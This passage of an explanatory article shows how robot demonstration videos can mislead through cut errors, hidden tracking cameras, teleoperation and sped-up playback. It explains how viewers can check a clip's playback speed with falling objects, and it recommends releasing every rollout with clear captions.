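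Cuts can also remove mistakes that the robot corrected. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models controlling a simulated robot arm on 40 tasks, each with a hidden obstacle such as a lock that turns the unusual way. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 50.0% of the 120 test cases on its first attempt, but 87% of those successes included an error that it then corrected. Only about eight first attempts were free of errors, but an editor who cut the errors out could make about 60 look clean. The model completed 86.7% of the cases within three attempts, so a video that showed only the final attempt at each case would make its success rate look higher than it was on the first attempt.

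Tracking cameras are easy to overlook because they are often outside the frame. Hizook's example is a video of small drones flying in tight formation at the University of Pennsylvania. Twenty infrared cameras, together worth $20,000 to $50,000, measured the drones' positions, but the video didn't mention them. The flight was real, but the drones would have needed another way to measure their positions to do the same outdoors.

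Prepared surroundings can be just as hard to notice. Epoch AI describes a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that helps assemble a simple shelf. The robot positions the planks, a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has purpose-built handles. Epoch AI also noticed that a different robot, filmed opening a lock, turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock.

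In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), the roboticist Dipam Patel advises viewers to be very doubtful that a robot is acting autonomously unless a company or paper explicitly claims it. The lack of such a claim doesn't prove that a person was in control. Patel also suggests asking whether the robot is seeing the test environment for the first time or repeating a task in the place where it learned it.

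### Testing the speed with a falling object

Casual viewers rarely notice a modest change in playback speed, but a dropped object can serve as a clock. An object that starts at rest and falls freely from height h takes a time of √(2h/g) to land, where g is 9.81 m/s². From 1 metre, that is 0.45 seconds. If the video plays s times faster than real time, the fall takes 0.45/s seconds on the screen. A viewer who assumes normal speed would then calculate this value for gravity:

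apparent gravity = 2h / (time on screen)² = s² × g

| Playback speed | Time on screen for a 1-metre drop | Frames at 30 a second | Apparent gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half speed | 0.90 s | 27 | 2.5 m/s² |
| Real time | 0.45 s | 13.5 | 9.8 m/s² |
| 2 times | 0.23 s | 6.8 | 39 m/s² |
| 4 times | 0.11 s | 3.4 | 157 m/s² |
| 10 times | 0.05 s | 1.4 | 981 m/s² |

The viewer estimates the height of the drop from something of known size, counts the frames from release to landing, and divides the time the fall should take by the time it takes on screen. A 1-metre drop should take 0.45 seconds. If it takes 7 frames at 30 frames a second, it lasts 0.23 seconds on screen, so the video is playing at about 1.9 times real time. An error of one frame either way gives a range from 1.7 to 2.3. An error of 20% in the height changes the estimated speed by only about 10%, because the fall time depends on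 the square root of the height.

The method is more precise with better equipment. Echiburu Fuenzalida and Fernández-Astudillo (2026), in *Does a Higher Frame Rate Improve the Measurement of g?*, filmed ten drops of a ball between marks 2 metres apart and used software to fit a curve to its positions. At 30 frames a second, their estimates of gravity averaged 9.79 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.38. That is about 4% in gravity, or 2% in playback speed, so doubled speed would be unmistakable, though a viewer without reference marks will get a less precise estimate.

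A swinging object can be an even better guide to a clip's playback speed. In the same study, estimates of gravitational acceleration from a 50-centimetre pendulum varied by only about 0.04 m/s², and they hardly changed when the frame rate fell from 120 to 10 frames per second. A small weight on a cord of that length takes 1.4 seconds to swing out and back, so a viewer can time several swings with a stopwatch.

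The test fails if somebody throws the object or if air slows it noticeably, as with a towel or a sheet of paper. It also doesn't work on a robot that topples over, because the robot's feet stay on the floor and so it isn't in free fall. The result applies only to the moment of the fall, and playback speed can change within a video. Epoch AI had trouble judging the speed of a robot putting earphones into their case because the speed-up varied during the clip.

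A very slow fall could mean slow motion, but it could also mean that an AI model generated the video. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, asked several video generators to show balls dropping from known heights. Average gravity in the generated clips was between 0.38 and 2.27 m/s². Because a video contains no guaranteed scale or clock, they also compared two balls dropped together from different heights h₁ and h₂. In a real video at any constant speed, the landing times obey

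t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂

Gravity, scale and playback speed all cancel out of the ratio. The generators often got this ratio wrong, so a clip with the wrong ratio is suspect, although newer generators may pass the test. Because playback speed cancels out, the ratio can't show whether somebody sped up a genuine recording.

### Company demonstrations

In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers noticed the hand of a person just off camera slipping into the frame. The robot was copying that person's movements. The clip was evidence that the robot's arms and hands could fold a shirt under human control, but not evidence about a learned policy.

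Other companies soon started labeling their videos. Quartz reported that the Chinese company Astribot put the words "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video in which its robot also folded a shirt. A founder of Figure said that one of its videos used no remote control, ran at normal speed and was filmed continuously. The founder's statement covers three items on the checklist, but not the number of attempts.

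In October 2024, Tesla released a video of Optimus walking, handing out drinks and climbing stairs. Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes ‘Autonomous’ Robot Look Cooler With Sped-Up Video* pointed out that the footage ran at 2, 8 or even 10 times real time at different points. Tesla disclosed this in small corner labels, but viewers who missed them could have badly misjudged the robot's speed. The word "autonomous" appeared on screen for most of the video but not while the robot climbed the stairs. Gizmodo took this to mean that a person was controlling the robot then, which is plausible, but Tesla didn't answer the site's questions. The video also showed an unexplained tether and did not include the number of takes.

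Playback-speed labels work better in the corner of the video than outside the picture. Hizook describes a video of a robot folding towels at 50 times real speed, with the speed given in the title. The robot needed 20 to 25 minutes per towel, but the news site CNET reported that it could fold up to 25 towels per minute. Even the sped-up video showed only two or three towels a minute, so the reporter had probably reversed "25 minutes per towel".

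In late 2026, robot videos were still labelled inconsistently as to who or what was in control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, five had no label for who or what was in control, and one had no captions to check. Ten hand-picked videos are too few to estimate how common such labelling is.

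When the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented its humanoid IRON in November 2025, the robot walked like a fashion model, and many viewers insisted that it was a woman in disguise. XPeng did cut the robot open, but accounts differ on when. Gordon (2025), in *China’s robots—from ‘factory brains’ to vacuums that can pick up your socks*, writes that an engineer did so to answer rumors on social media. According to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*, XPeng first released a video of the robot's inner parts, then cut through the covering of its leg on stage the day after the debut. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* places the cut during the original presentation on 5 November and adds that some people still suspected a person with a prosthetic leg.

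Few simulated or real robots have received such strong, if informal, evidence that their walk looks natural. But cutting open the leg showed only whether there was a person inside. It couldn't show whether a policy or a remote operator was controlling the robot, how many rehearsals had ended in a fall, or how the robot would walk on a rougher floor. Live Science's *Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly* reported that XPeng had ruled out household chores for the near future because of the safety risks in messy homes.

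### The case for selected clips

There are good reasons to publish selected clips. One uncut take is enough to prove that a behavior is possible, which may be the main result if no robot has done it before. A short clip can also explain a method faster than several pages of text. A viewer who sees a robot slide a thin card to the edge of a table and grip the overhang understands the strategy at once and doesn't need to see 50 more repetitions.

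The journalist Evan Ackerman wrote *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video* for the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, a professional body for roboticists. Ackerman recommends a length of one to three minutes and argues that a good video "selectively highlights the most interesting parts" of the research. Viewers who want more can read the paper. Ackerman also likes to see about 15 seconds of failures at the end, and wants any help the robot receives stated on the video itself.

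This argument works for the claims that a behavior is possible and that a method works in a certain way. It is weaker when people use the same clips to support other claims:

- **"The robot does this reliably."** Selection removes the very failures that a viewer would need to count. Epoch AI gives an average reliability of around 52% for a set of difficult tasks demonstrated by the company Physical Intelligence. At that rate, ten attempts yield at least three good takes 96% of the time.
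- **"Our method is better than the old one."** A good take of one method next to a typical take of another shows mostly how somebody chose the clips. Even the best takes of both can mislead, because a method with more attempts has a better chance of an exceptional one.
- **"It works with new objects."** *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that the sample for this claim is the number of objects, not the number of rollouts. A hundred clips with the same three cups are a sample of three.
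- **"It will soon be useful at home."** Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is much harder than one backflip on a stage. A single demonstration can't cover that range.

Rodney Brooks's warning that people overestimate a robot's general competence applies especially to humanoids. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer could, and that many startups exploit this assumption to raise money. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, Hausman included, are poor judges of what is impressive in robotics, because acrobatics can be easier for a robot than picking up a can.

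Ackerman's advice relies on the paper to supply what the video leaves out. Most people never read the paper, as Hizook argued in 2012, and those who do may not find the number of trials, which many papers omit. Selected clips can reasonably summarize a complete record, but they can't replace it.

### Releasing every rollout

Researchers can publish their other recordings alongside a short video. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) describe the 3,718 labelled episodes they released from the ArmnetBench tests on real robot arms. Of these, 600 are demonstrations by a person controlling the arm, and 3,118 are rollouts of seven policies. An operator labelled 724 rollouts as successes, 106 as successes with a poor finish and 2,288 as failures, which is 73.4% of the rollouts.

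The 724 successes would fill a few hours of video with no failures. The full set also shows where the policies failed. On one task, pushing a cable into a holder, all 270 rollouts failed. A highlight video would leave that task out, and viewers would not know the team had tried it.

Such releases seem to be rare. The team compared eight other real-robot benchmarks and found that none had published policy rollouts labeled as successes or failures. They describe the comparison as qualitative and the eight as representative, so other laboratories may have released similar collections.

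The work involved is a weak reason for not keeping the recordings. *ArmnetBench v0.1* estimates that an operator supervising three robot stations at once spent about ten seconds of active work on each rollout, to reset the scene and score the result, and the cameras were already running. Watching the whole collection would take about 26 hours, but viewers can sort it by task and result and watch a sample.

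Even a full release can contain editing that affects a viewer's judgment. Selvaraj and colleagues cut successful rollouts at the moment of completion but let failures run until the operator stopped them. A person or program could therefore guess the result from a clip's length or the idle time at its end. The team warns about this and recommends clips of matched length for training. Cutting at completion also removes evidence of what happened next, such as whether a stack of blocks stayed up. The team didn't record the objects' starting positions either, so nobody can check whether the successes came from easier arrangements.

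The LEAF team released 1,043 successful and 2,260 failed trajectories, all from simulation, together with the models' recorded reasoning. Failures make up 68% of the set, partly because the researchers designed every task to defeat the obvious strategy, so that percentage doesn't estimate how often robots fail at ordinary tasks. The collection is more useful for studying how the models failed and whether they detected their failures.

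### A model caption

A caption can give viewers most of the missing information in a few sentences. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a useful example in their sample report on a robot that puts an energy bar on a tray. They state that each policy ran 12 times on one day and 8 times four days later, that the evaluator didn't know which policy was running and had no part in training, and that a collision with another object didn't count as a failure. Without that last detail, a viewer who sees a collision might score the clip as a failure. *Physical AI* also recommends reporting the versions of the model and the code, so that other people can find the exact policy in the video.

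For an imaginary humanoid, the caption might read:

> A humanoid robot walks 10 metres across a flat laboratory floor. We made 50 attempts in a row with one fixed policy, and 38 succeeded. Success means crossing the line within 15 seconds without a fall or human contact. The robot fell 9 times and stopped short 3 times. A program chose three successes and one failure at random from the 50 recordings. All clips play at real speed, without cuts, and continue for five seconds after the finish or failure. The policy controlled every joint, and a person gave only the start signal. Four ceiling cameras measured the robot's position. We trained five policies with different random seeds and, before filming, chose the one with the highest success rate in simulation. The five rates were 94%, 90%, 71%, 40% and 12%. All 50 recordings and the policy file are on the project page.

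A reader can calculate a success rate of 76% from the counts, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 86%. Showing three successes and one failure also gives casual viewers roughly the right impression, because it matches that rate closely. The five simulated rates show that two of the five runs failed more often than they succeeded, which matters to anyone who plans to train the method again.

People often share a video without its caption, so the most important facts should also stay on the screen: "Real speed. Autonomous, with ceiling cameras. 38 of 50 attempts succeeded."
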